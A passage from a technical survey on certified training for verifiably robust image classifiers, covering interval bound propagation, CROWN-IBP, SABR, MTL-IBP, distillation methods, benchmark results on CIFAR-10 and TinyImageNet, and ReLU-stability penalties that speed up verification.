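If all the dual variables are zero, the method reduces to plain interval bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues tested that case, and it did only slightly worse than the learned verifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the IBP paper, many of the same people dropped the second network and got better results from interval bounds with a careful training schedule.

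#### Starting tight and finishing loose

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound mainly at the beginning of training, when intervals are at their worst. It first runs IBP forwards to get limits l and u for every neuron. Then it works backwards from the margin:

1. It replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines. The upper one is the top edge of the triangle. The lower one is either 0 or z, whichever fits the range from l to u better.
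2. The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. Where a weight is positive, the method uses the lower line, and where it is negative, the upper line. The margin now has a lower bound that is a linear function of the layer before.
3. It repeats this down to the pixels, and then sets each pixel to whichever end of its range gives the lowest value.

The full CROWN method runs such a backward pass for every neuron in the network. CROWN-IBP needs it only for the final margins, which takes about as many times longer than running the network as there are classes. The two bounds then go into one loss:

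κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver, computed on (1 − β) · v_IBP + β · v_CROWN

Here v_IBP and v_CROWN are the two lower bounds on the margins. An average of two valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound, so the verified loss stays above the true worst-case loss for every β between 0 and 1. Usually β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so training finishes on pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255, the best results came from keeping β at 1 throughout.

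CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but not always. In the two-neuron example, CROWN gives 0.4 − a with either choice of lower line, the same as intervals. On networks trained with IBP, intervals can be much better. The CROWN-IBP paper reports an MNIST network for which IBP left 10.68% of the test images misclassified or unproved at a radius of 0.3, while CROWN left 65% and Wong and Kolter's bound left 98%. One reason is that CROWN can use the line z as a ReLU's lower bound, which is negative whenever z is, while the interval for a ReLU's output never goes below zero. Training against one bound can therefore produce a network that this bound verifies well but a normally tighter bound mostly fails to verify. A developer who plans to use a different verifier for the final check should test for this early.

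### Giving up the sound bound

All the losses so far are at or above the true worst-case loss. But the leading methods since about 2023 mix interval bounds with an attack, so their loss can be lower than the true worst case.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes interval bounds over a smaller box. It runs an attack to find a bad input, then draws a box of radius τε around that input, where τ is between 0 and 1. If this box would stick out of B(x), SABR moves the centre inwards until it fits. The loss is the verified loss for the small box:

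L_SABR = L_ver over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ τε for all i

where c is the centre. At τ = 1 this is ordinary IBP, and at τ = 0 it is adversarial training. Smaller boxes give much tighter intervals, but the bound no longer covers the rest of B(x), where there may be a counterexample that the attack missed.

In the two-neuron example, suppose τ is 0.1 and the attack chooses a centre of 0.5, so x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Each ReLU then has the same narrow range, and the interval lower bound is 0.4a − 0.6a + 0.4 = 0.4 − 0.2a. With a = 1 this is 0.2, so SABR need not reduce a to make the bound positive. But the interval lower bound over the full box is still −0.6, so the proof again needs a split on the sign of x.

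MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted sum of the two estimates instead:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L_ver(x, y)

CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss, adding (1 − α) times the margins at x_adv to α times the interval lower bounds. For the usual losses, the MTL-IBP value is at least as large as the CC-IBP value.

Neither is a sound bound. Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst case is 2, and the interval bound is 10. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.099 + 0.1 = 0.199, about a tenth of the true worst case. Values this small are normal. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested eight weights for the interval term in a similar loss, all between 0.0005 and 0.05. The interval bound can be so much larger than the attack's loss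 that even a small share of it strongly affects the network's weights.

De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if adjusting a single setting can move it continuously from the attack's loss up to the verified loss, without ever decreasing. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all qualify. This is meant to let developers use only as much of the interval bound as they need to keep the network provable. TAPS, a similar method, uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate.

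A low value of such a loss is not a proof, and interval bounds may no longer be tight enough to provide one, so a complete verifier is run after training. De Palma, for example, allows branch and bound up to 600 seconds per image. The final proofs are still sound, but training and verification are again partly separate. The loss favours narrow intervals, which should help any verifier, but no term in it measures how many cases branch and bound will have to check.

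Kaulen and colleagues close part of this gap when they choose settings such as τ and α. Complete verification takes far too long to run on every candidate, so their search scores each trained network with a faster, incomplete verifier and uses the complete one only for the final assessment. The incomplete verifier therefore influences the parameters indirectly, through the choice of settings.

Even after pure IBP training, local robustness has to be proved separately around each new image, because the bounds in the loss only cover boxes around the training images. Each proof takes two extra runs of the network with IBP and can take minutes with branch and bound. Other specifications, such as the collision-avoidance property for ACAS Xu, have one fixed input set. If training ends with a sound bound over that whole set that meets the specification, the bound is the proof, and the verifier only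 has to recompute it for the final parameters.

### Learning from a teacher that cannot be verified

Adversarially trained networks classify better than certified ones but are very hard to verify. Two methods from 2026 use them as teachers in a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both methods, the developer first adversarially trains a teacher with the student's architecture on the same task, then freezes it.

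De Palma's CC-DIST trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values that go into the last layer. Let h(x′) be the student's features on a perturbed image and t the teacher's features on the original. Ideally, training would lower the largest squared distance between h(x′) and t over the whole box, but that maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so De Palma estimates it in the same two ways. An attack gives a value that is too low. IBP gives an interval for each feature, and the squared distance from a point to a value in an interval is largest at one of the ends, so using those ends gives a value at least as high as the maximum.

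CC-DIST mixes the two. For each feature i it computes

lowᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · (interval lower limit)
highᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · (interval upper limit)

and the complete loss is

L_CC-IBP + γ · Σᵢ max{ (lowᵢ − tᵢ)², (highᵢ − tᵢ)² }

De Palma sets γ to 5 divided by the number of features. Both loss terms use the same α, and because the last layer is linear, the mixed features exactly determine the mixed margins in the CC-IBP loss. The two terms therefore affect the same quantities. The distillation term favors features that stay near the teacher's and have narrow intervals around them.

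According to De Palma, adversarial training arguably learns a more effective representation of the images, and the student can copy some of it while the interval terms keep the student verifiable. The experiments fit this explanation. Students of ordinarily trained teachers did worse, so the teacher's robustness matters as well as its accuracy. The students' provability can't have come from the teachers, since on two of the four benchmarks the verifier couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first 500 test images.

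AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher away from the bounds altogether. It compares probabilities, which a network gets by exponentiating its scores and dividing each by the total. If T is the teacher's list of probabilities for the original image and P is the student's list for the attacked one, the loss is

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · Σⱼ Tⱼ ln(Tⱼ / Pⱼ) + α · L_ver(x, y)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists match and positive otherwise. Melis and colleagues prove that, for a fixed attacked image, this divergence has the same gradient as the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. The gradient with respect to the score for class j is Pⱼ − Tⱼ.

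They explain the benefit in terms of the margin. Ordinary adversarial training uses a target probability of 1 for the correct class. No finite scores achieve that, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. A teacher that gives the correct class 0.9 and a rival 0.1 sets a finite target margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Once the student reaches it, the attack term no longer increases the margin. This could also make the interval bounds easier to control, because larger margins tend to need larger weights, which widen the intervals. That effect is conjecture, and the interval term still uses the correct label, so larger guaranteed margins continue to lower that part of the loss. Melis and colleagues say only that the smoother objective may be a principled way to improve certified training.

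The student does need to be trained on attacked images. In a test without the interval term, students trained to imitate the teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had less than half of the teacher's accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255, and almost none of it at 8/255. Students trained to give the teacher's answers on attacked images kept almost all of the teacher's accuracy under attack.

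The first term of AD-CERT is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the method doesn't fit De Palma's definition of an expressive loss, but it behaves much like one in practice. As α falls, clean and attack-tested accuracy rise, and certified accuracy rises at first and then collapses. Both methods add a full adversarial training run before certified training starts, and both still run a complete verifier at the end. AD-CERT also risks passing on its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misclassifies a training image, the first term trains the student toward the wrong answer, and only the interval term, which has a small weight, uses the correct label.

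## What training against a bound costs in accuracy, and why

On CIFAR-10, the best provable networks are 8 to 34 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. This gap depends mostly on the perturbation radius.

### The current figures

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. Every row uses a version of CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network on which most papers in the field compare methods. The ordinary network and the first two certified rows come from CTBENCH, for which Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one library and tuned each one. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned several of these methods over a wider range of settings. The adversarial row describes the teachers De Palma used for CC-DIST, and its certified figures cover only the first 500 test images. AD-CERT,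 by Melis and colleagues, is the other distillation method. The last row repeats the figures for the standard-width networks from Kaulen's benchmark in the 2026 verification competition.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial (De Palma) | 88.23 / 1.2 | 78.16 / 0.0 | 47.18 / 17.4 |
| IBP (CTBENCH) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
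| MTL-IBP (CTBENCH) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 81.96 / 64.11 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST (De Palma) | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP (competition networks) | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

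Gaps of less than half a point mean little here, because Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they retrained the same settings with three random seeds. The certified accuracies at 8/255 therefore show almost no difference between methods. Plain IBP, the oldest certified method in the table, reaches 35.3%, and the newest reaches 35.8%.

Training against a bound barely reduces accuracy on easy tasks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy, compared with 99.50% clean accuracy for ordinary training. The drop is larger on ImageNet64, a set of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher classified 40.3% of those images correctly, while the student trained against a bound classified 28.2% correctly.

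The 17.4% in the adversarial row is surprising because that network was trained without a bound. Mao and colleagues had estimated the certified accuracy of their own adversarially trained TinyImageNet network at about zero, after a verifier failed on the first ten images. Ten images are too few to rule out a figure like De Palma's.

### Pareto fronts and under-tuned baselines

Most of these methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as α in MTL-IBP, so a network's two accuracies depend on where the developer set it. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other dominates. In Kaulen and colleagues' study, the SABR network had 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP network had 79.87% and 64.54%, so neither dominates the other.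 Both dominate CTBENCH's SABR network, which had 77.86% and 63.61%.

To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each method and benchmark. They used an automated search to choose each new combination of settings based on earlier results. The search varied the learning rate, training schedule, training radius, attack and the trade-off itself.

The search often beat published results by a wide margin, so earlier papers had under-tuned their methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, went from 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy in CTBENCH to 76.33% and 60.94% after the search. Part of the explanation is that later papers had removed κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, which turned out to be one of the most influential settings.

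Faulty code accounts for some of the shortfall too. Mao and colleagues found published implementations in which the batch normalisation statistics changed between two parts of the same training step. They could not fully separate the effect of such errors from that of tuning, and tried in only one case, IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The published settings gave 93.1% certified accuracy in the original code and 93.18% in theirs, and new settings raised this to 93.8%.

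Recent progress looks smaller when the baselines are stronger. On that MNIST benchmark, the best newer method led IBP by 0.52 points in the literature but by only 0.15 in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, including plain IBP, contributed networks to the joint front. At the smaller radii, however, they found SABR and MTL-IBP further ahead than earlier papers had shown, especially in clean accuracy.

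The ranking of the two distillation methods is just as sensitive to tuning. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below the figure De Palma reported.

All the figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice "clearly problematic" but followed it so that others could compare results. When the team instead chose settings by their results on a fifth of the training images, the fronts for CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. If the networks also had fewer images to train on, that could explain some of the drop.

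### Paying with verification time

Verifying a network often takes longer than training it. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP took about 10 hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and the verifier then took about 75 hours on the test set. IBP took about 3 hours to train and about 36 to verify. But on TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP took 42 hours to train and less than 2 to verify.

Searching for good settings multiplies the computing time. For MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours on the search at 2/255 and about 1,310 hours verifying the ten networks it produced. Limiting verification to 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000 would have cut it to 208 hours and left the front nearly unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than keep extending time limits to gain a few more proofs.

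The more accurate networks also need stronger verifiers. The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that three verifiers of increasing strength proved robust at 2/255 in CTBENCH. The last column gives attack-tested accuracy.

| Training | Clean | Intervals only | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch and bound | Attack-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
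| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Intervals alone give nearly every available proof for the IBP network but almost none for the MTL-IBP network. A user without enough compute for branch and bound therefore gets a much lower certified accuracy with MTL-IBP than with IBP. So part of the progress in clean accuracy since 2018 depends on better verifiers, which let developers put less weight on tight intervals during training.

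The last two columns also show that a better verifier could add at most 3.3 points for the MTL-IBP network and 0.1 for the IBP network. The rest of the loss comes from the networks' parameters. Switching to a different verifier also makes little difference. When Mao and colleagues ran a second branch-and-bound tool on a network trained at this radius, the two tools disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

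### Why looser bounds train better networks

Experiments have mostly found that training with tighter bounds gives worse networks, even though tighter bounds should help if loose ones make training prevent errors that could never happen. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, at a radius of 0.3, and verified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, by plotting the share of images it proved robust at each radius and taking the area under the curve.

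| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. CROWN-IBP here trains on its tighter bound throughout, without the usual switch to intervals. IBP again came first on other datasets and networks, except for one network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points.

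A short theorem in the same paper shows that, with perfect training, a relaxation that always gives tighter bounds than another can never do worse. Anything provable about a network with the looser relaxation is also provable with the tighter one, and this includes the network on which the looser one does best. hBox is provably tighter than IBP in this sense but still came out three points lower, so training must have missed better parameters, and tightness itself is not at fault.

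#### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties that make a bound hard to optimise. One is discontinuity. Let x range from −1 to 1 and let

f(x) = ReLU(x + w) + 1

where w is the only parameter. For every w up to 1, the lowest value of f is 1. When w is 0 or slightly less, CROWN picks 0 as the ReLU's lower line and gets the correct bound of 1. When w is slightly more than 0, it switches to the ReLU's input z, which can fall to w − 1, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. Gradient descent relies on the slope at the current value of w, and the slope gives no warning of the drop. Interval bounds give 1 on both sides.

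hBox has a similar problem with cancelling neurons. It uses intervals for unstable neurons and the exact equation for neurons that are always on. For ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0, its lower bound sinks towards −2 as w rises to 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1, where both neurons become stable. Just before the jump, the slope pushes w the other way.

The other property is sensitivity, or how sharply the bound can bend as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and wrote the final bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For IBP the degree is 1 however deep the network is, so the bound consists of straight pieces. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) for the upper line of an unstable neuron, and both u and l depend on δ, so the degree multiplies at every layer. For a network with three layers of weighted sums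 and 100 neurons in each, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. Real bounds may bend far less, but functions of this kind can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Comparing five relaxations cannot prove this explanation because they differ in too many ways. A further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more persuasive. They loosened the intervals before each ReLU. One version always widened them by a fixed amount ω at each end. Other versions widened them by at most ω, but the amount jumped as the interval's endpoints moved. With ω = 1, the fixed version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with the most frequent jumps averaged 57.0% over four runs, although its bounds were tighter. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, slightly better than the fixed version, so a little discontinuity does no great harm. Tightness matters too, since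 increasing ω to 3 in the fixed version reduced its certified accuracy to 45.4%.

They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations. Removing the jumps or the sensitivity usually loosened the bounds or introduced a new defect, and no repaired version beat IBP. De Palma cites later work by Balauca and colleagues, who smooth the loss with random noise so that training can use tight relaxations. Mao and colleagues still considered intervals the most effective choice in 2025.

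The paradox seems to depend on the radius. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii: 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 8/255 for colour images. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' tuned CROWN-IBP network beats every IBP network they list, by about 5 points in certified accuracy and at least 5 in clean accuracy. They got their best results at 2/255 by keeping a large share of the tighter bound to the end of training, but at 8/255 they had to reduce that share almost to zero.

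### What tight intervals demand of the weights

Easy optimisation explains why IBP beats other bounds, but not why IBP networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. A network without ReLUs can compute 3x − x with two neurons. For each unit that x moves, the output moves by 2, but interval bounds add the absolute values of the coefficients, 3 and −1, and allow for 4. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define propagation tightness as the ratio of the true width to the interval width. It is 0.5 here, and would be 1 if the intervals were exact. For a ReLU network, they compute it from the linear function that the network follows very close to a given input.

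In a network with two linear layers, tightness is 1 only if all paths from any one input to any one output push that output in the same direction, which severely limits what the network can compute. For example, a network with tightness 1, two inputs p and q, two outputs, and no zero weights cannot output both p + q and p − q, which a rotation by 45 degrees requires. If p and q both raise the first output and p raises the second, q must raise the second too. With d inputs and d outputs, there are d² effects of an input on an output, and at most 2d − 1 of them can have a freely chosen sign, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

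Training against intervals pushes a network towards this restricted set. In the theory for linear networks, tightness at the start of training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and IBP training then raises it. In experiments with ReLU networks, IBP training raised tightness almost to 1. Methods such as SABR raised it less, by an amount that depended on the size of the box they propagate, and had better results. Training methods that do not use intervals barely changed tightness. The findings suggest making networks wider but not deeper, and wider networks improved certified accuracy.

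CTBENCH extended the measurements to more methods. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tighter the network, the lower its certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. Branch and bound therefore needed a weaker restriction on the network than interval proofs do. At the larger radii, all the networks were much tighter, and certified accuracy had no clear relation to tightness.

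The tuned settings follow the same pattern. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best weight for the interval loss was 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's best box had a tenth of the training radius at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. The loss of accuracy is greatest at the larger radius, where nobody has yet found a way to relax the pressure towards tight intervals without losing the proofs.

### Whether provable networks have to be less accurate

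Baader and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier that is robust with some margin can be closely approximated by a network that is verifiable with interval bounds. This rules out one possible reason for the accuracy loss, that no accurate network can be verified this way. Jovanović and colleagues remark that certified training falls far short of this theoretical limit. However, the approximating network may need far more neurons than CNN-7 has.

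*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves, as its main theorem, that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification on those points that interval bounds cannot prove. This is compatible with the result of Baader and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Baader and colleagues fix a tolerance and then find a network that meets it, while in the impossibility theorem the network is fixed first and the specification is chosen afterwards. Networks with a single hidden layer face a stronger limit, since there are finite sets of well-separated points that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness.

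*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for a larger class of functions of one input than intervals do. But even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot be exact for some simple functions of several inputs, whichever network computes them. A classifier only needs bounds tight enough to keep the margin positive, not exact ones, so none of these theorems forces a loss of accuracy on photographs.

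These results don't establish whether anyone can find the right network. Wang's theorem shows that constructing one is hard in general, and in the paradox of loose bounds, gradient descent fails at an easier version of the task. Neither establishes how much accuracy a better search would recover on CIFAR-10.

#### Overlap between classes

Another argument is that the data themselves limit certified accuracy. If the box around a photograph of a cat intersects the box around a photograph of a dog, no classifier can be correct throughout both. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun develop this idea using the Bayes error, the error that even an ideal classifier makes because the same input can belong to more than one class. Requiring one answer throughout each box in effect blurs the classes into each other, which raises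 the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimate that certified accuracy cannot exceed about 67%.

The competition network in the table, at 66.04%, is already close to that ceiling, and its true robust accuracy may be higher than the ceiling. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher classified 73.26% of images correctly under AutoAttack. If the ceiling is right, the attacks must have missed counterexamples for at least 6% of all images. That is possible, but the estimated ceiling may be wrong, because it is hard to determine from a finite sample how much classes overlap in 3,072 dimensions. A person would hardly notice a change of 2/255 per pixel, so it would be very unlikely to make them mistake a cat for a dog.

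Even a correct ceiling would explain only part of the gap, because it applies to every classifier, provable or not. It could account for accuracy that adversarially trained networks also lose, but it cannot explain why provable networks do worse than adversarially trained ones.

### Dividing up the loss

Adversarial training aims at the same robustness without requiring a proof, so it gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost to robustness itself. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher has 3 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary network, and the best provable network has almost 5 points less than the teacher. At 8/255, the two gaps are 13 and 21 points. On TinyImageNet, they are about 1 and 3 points, taking CC-DIST as the most accurate provable network.

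The first step may understate or overstate how much accuracy a network must give up to be robust. Adversarially trained networks are far from fully robust, and a fully robust network might have to give up more. But adversarial training may also miss better parameters. In CTBENCH, a newer variant called EDAC raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 35.93% to 42.48% with no loss of clean accuracy. The provable networks do worse than their teachers under attack as well as on clean inputs, so greater robustness does not explain the accuracy lost in the second step.

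Poor optimisation clearly accounts for part of the second step at small radii. If a new training method improves both clean and certified accuracy with the same architecture and a comparable verifier, neither the architecture nor the demand for a proof can have made the earlier shortfall unavoidable. Retuning CROWN-IBP achieved this, as did distillation, which on TinyImageNet raised De Palma's clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255, distillation added a point of clean accuracy but no measurable certified accuracy.

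The relaxation is the more likely cause at 8/255, where training needs a heavy interval term. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet, a type of network that limits how fast its outputs can change and does not use ReLUs, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at this radius. That is 4.5 points more than any ReLU network in the table and only about 2 points below EDAC's attack-tested accuracy, so the plateau near 35% doesn't come from the data or from the demand for a proof. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, but nobody has proved it. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, much lower than that of the best ReLU networks.

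Even at 8/255, the evidence does not fully separate the effect of the relaxation from that of the optimisation, because every leading method for ReLU networks trains with intervals. Mao and colleagues checked how often networks trained with six of these methods lack a proof for the same CIFAR-10 images. If the failures were independent, all six networks would lack a proof for about 766 of the 10,000 test images, but the actual number was 5,206. Some of those images may be hard for any classifier, and others may be hard only for networks trained on interval bounds.

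## Making a network easier to verify through its structure

Certified training loses accuracy partly because the network has to keep a computed bound tight. Other methods change the properties that slow the verifier down, such as unstable neurons or dense weights, without changing the worst-case loss. Some restrict the architecture so much that a proof takes one line of arithmetic.

### Unstable neurons

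A neuron is stable if it is always on or always off over the input set. Branch and bound may have to consider up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons, while stable neurons add none. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200, all unstable. Each neuron that becomes stable halves the maximum number of cases, whether training stabilises it or the verifier does so by computing tighter ranges, as in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

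The count 2ᵏ is only an upper limit. *SART* (2026) shows that unstable neurons do not each need a separate yes-or-no variable. In the earlier network of 20 cancelling pairs, for example, 40 neurons are unstable, but the two in each pair switch together, so there are only 2²⁰ cases.

### Penalising instability and removing weights

Xiao and colleagues proposed designing training and verification together. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum lies between l and u over the box around a training image. They add this penalty to the loss for each neuron:

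−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the range crosses zero, so unstable neurons get the higher penalties. A range from −1 to 3 gives 0.96, and a range from 1 to 3 gives −0.999. The limits come from interval bounds, which flag some stable neurons as unstable but never miss an unstable one. (ReluSplitter, which adds unstable neurons to make benchmarks harder, does the reverse.)

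This penalty does not lower a bound on the output, and it can even loosen one. Give both neurons in the cancelling example a shared constant b:

f(x) = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b) + 0.4

As b grows from 0 to 1, the penalty falls until both neurons are on for every x between −1 and 1. A verifier that tracks x as a symbol can then cancel them without splitting into cases. But the plain interval lower bound drops from −0.6 to −1.6.

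Xiao and colleagues also made the weights sparse, which shrinks the linear programs that many exact verifiers solve. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) and set weights with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. Then they removed ReLUs that rarely switch. A ReLU that was on for fewer than 10% of training images became a constant zero, and one that was off for fewer than 10% became a plain weighted sum. The table shows the effect on MNIST of adding these steps one at a time, at a perturbation radius of 0.1.

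| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with up to an hour for each, while the other rows cover the whole test set, with up to two minutes per image. The changes made before adding the stability penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point and cut the solving time more than 400-fold. This supports the claim that networks with almost the same accuracy can differ in how hard they are to verify because of their parameters.

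Across three radii on MNIST, the stability penalty alone made verification 4 to 13 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it made verification 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast and reduced accuracy more. At a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The penalty therefore made the network less robust, even though more of its correct predictions could be proved robust. Plain IBP training has since reached about 35% certified accuracy at that radius, with a larger network.

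The tanh penalty is almost flat for a very unstable neuron, such as one whose input ranges from −5 to 5, so gradient descent does little to stabilise it. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises the distance to stability, min(|l|, u), which has no flat region for unstable neurons. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces some unstable ReLUs with straight lines, which the verifier never has to split into cases, and pushes the others towards being always on or always off.

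### Keeping neurons consistent

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, do without interval bounds. They use an attack to find a nearby input x′ on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from the way they behave on x. The loss then favours parameters that keep the two alike:

L(f(x), y) − β · min over x′ in B(x) of [ Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ)/γᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

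vᵢ and v′ᵢ list the weighted sums in hidden layer i for the two inputs, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the lists. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs, and β sets the weight of the whole term. The divisor γᵢ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, which constrains larger layers less.

The cosine replaces a count of the neurons that switch, because a count has no useful gradient. It is a rough substitute, since the lists (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine above 0.999 even though the second neuron has switched. The loss also relies on an attack, so a verifier still has to check the trained network.

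Liu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they trained at a radius of 0.3 and ran αβ-CROWN on 1,000 images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with two minutes per image. The table gives the results at 0.2 for networks with 0.17 million and 1.9 million parameters. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Training | Small: proved | Small: stable neurons | Small: mean time | Large: proved | Large: stable neurons | Large: mean time |
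|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 71.3% | 66.1% | 30.2 s | 0.2% | 10.0% | 113.0 s |
| TRADES | 85.6% | 27.7% | 20.8 s | 2.3% | 17.2% | 111.8 s |
| Stability penalty | 71.8% | 20.5% | 39.1 s | 1.5% | 4.3% | 113.1 s |
| Neuron consistency | 91.8% | 68.0% | 8.7 s | 46.3% | 68.7% | 68.4 s |

The consistency networks had clean accuracies of 98.9% and 99.0%, within half a point of the best in each group. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to similar clean accuracies, and their method again led to the most proofs. But on MNIST at 0.3, αβ-CROWN proved nothing for the large network under any of the four methods. Even with consistency training, which made 52.5% of the network's neurons stable, too many remained unstable.

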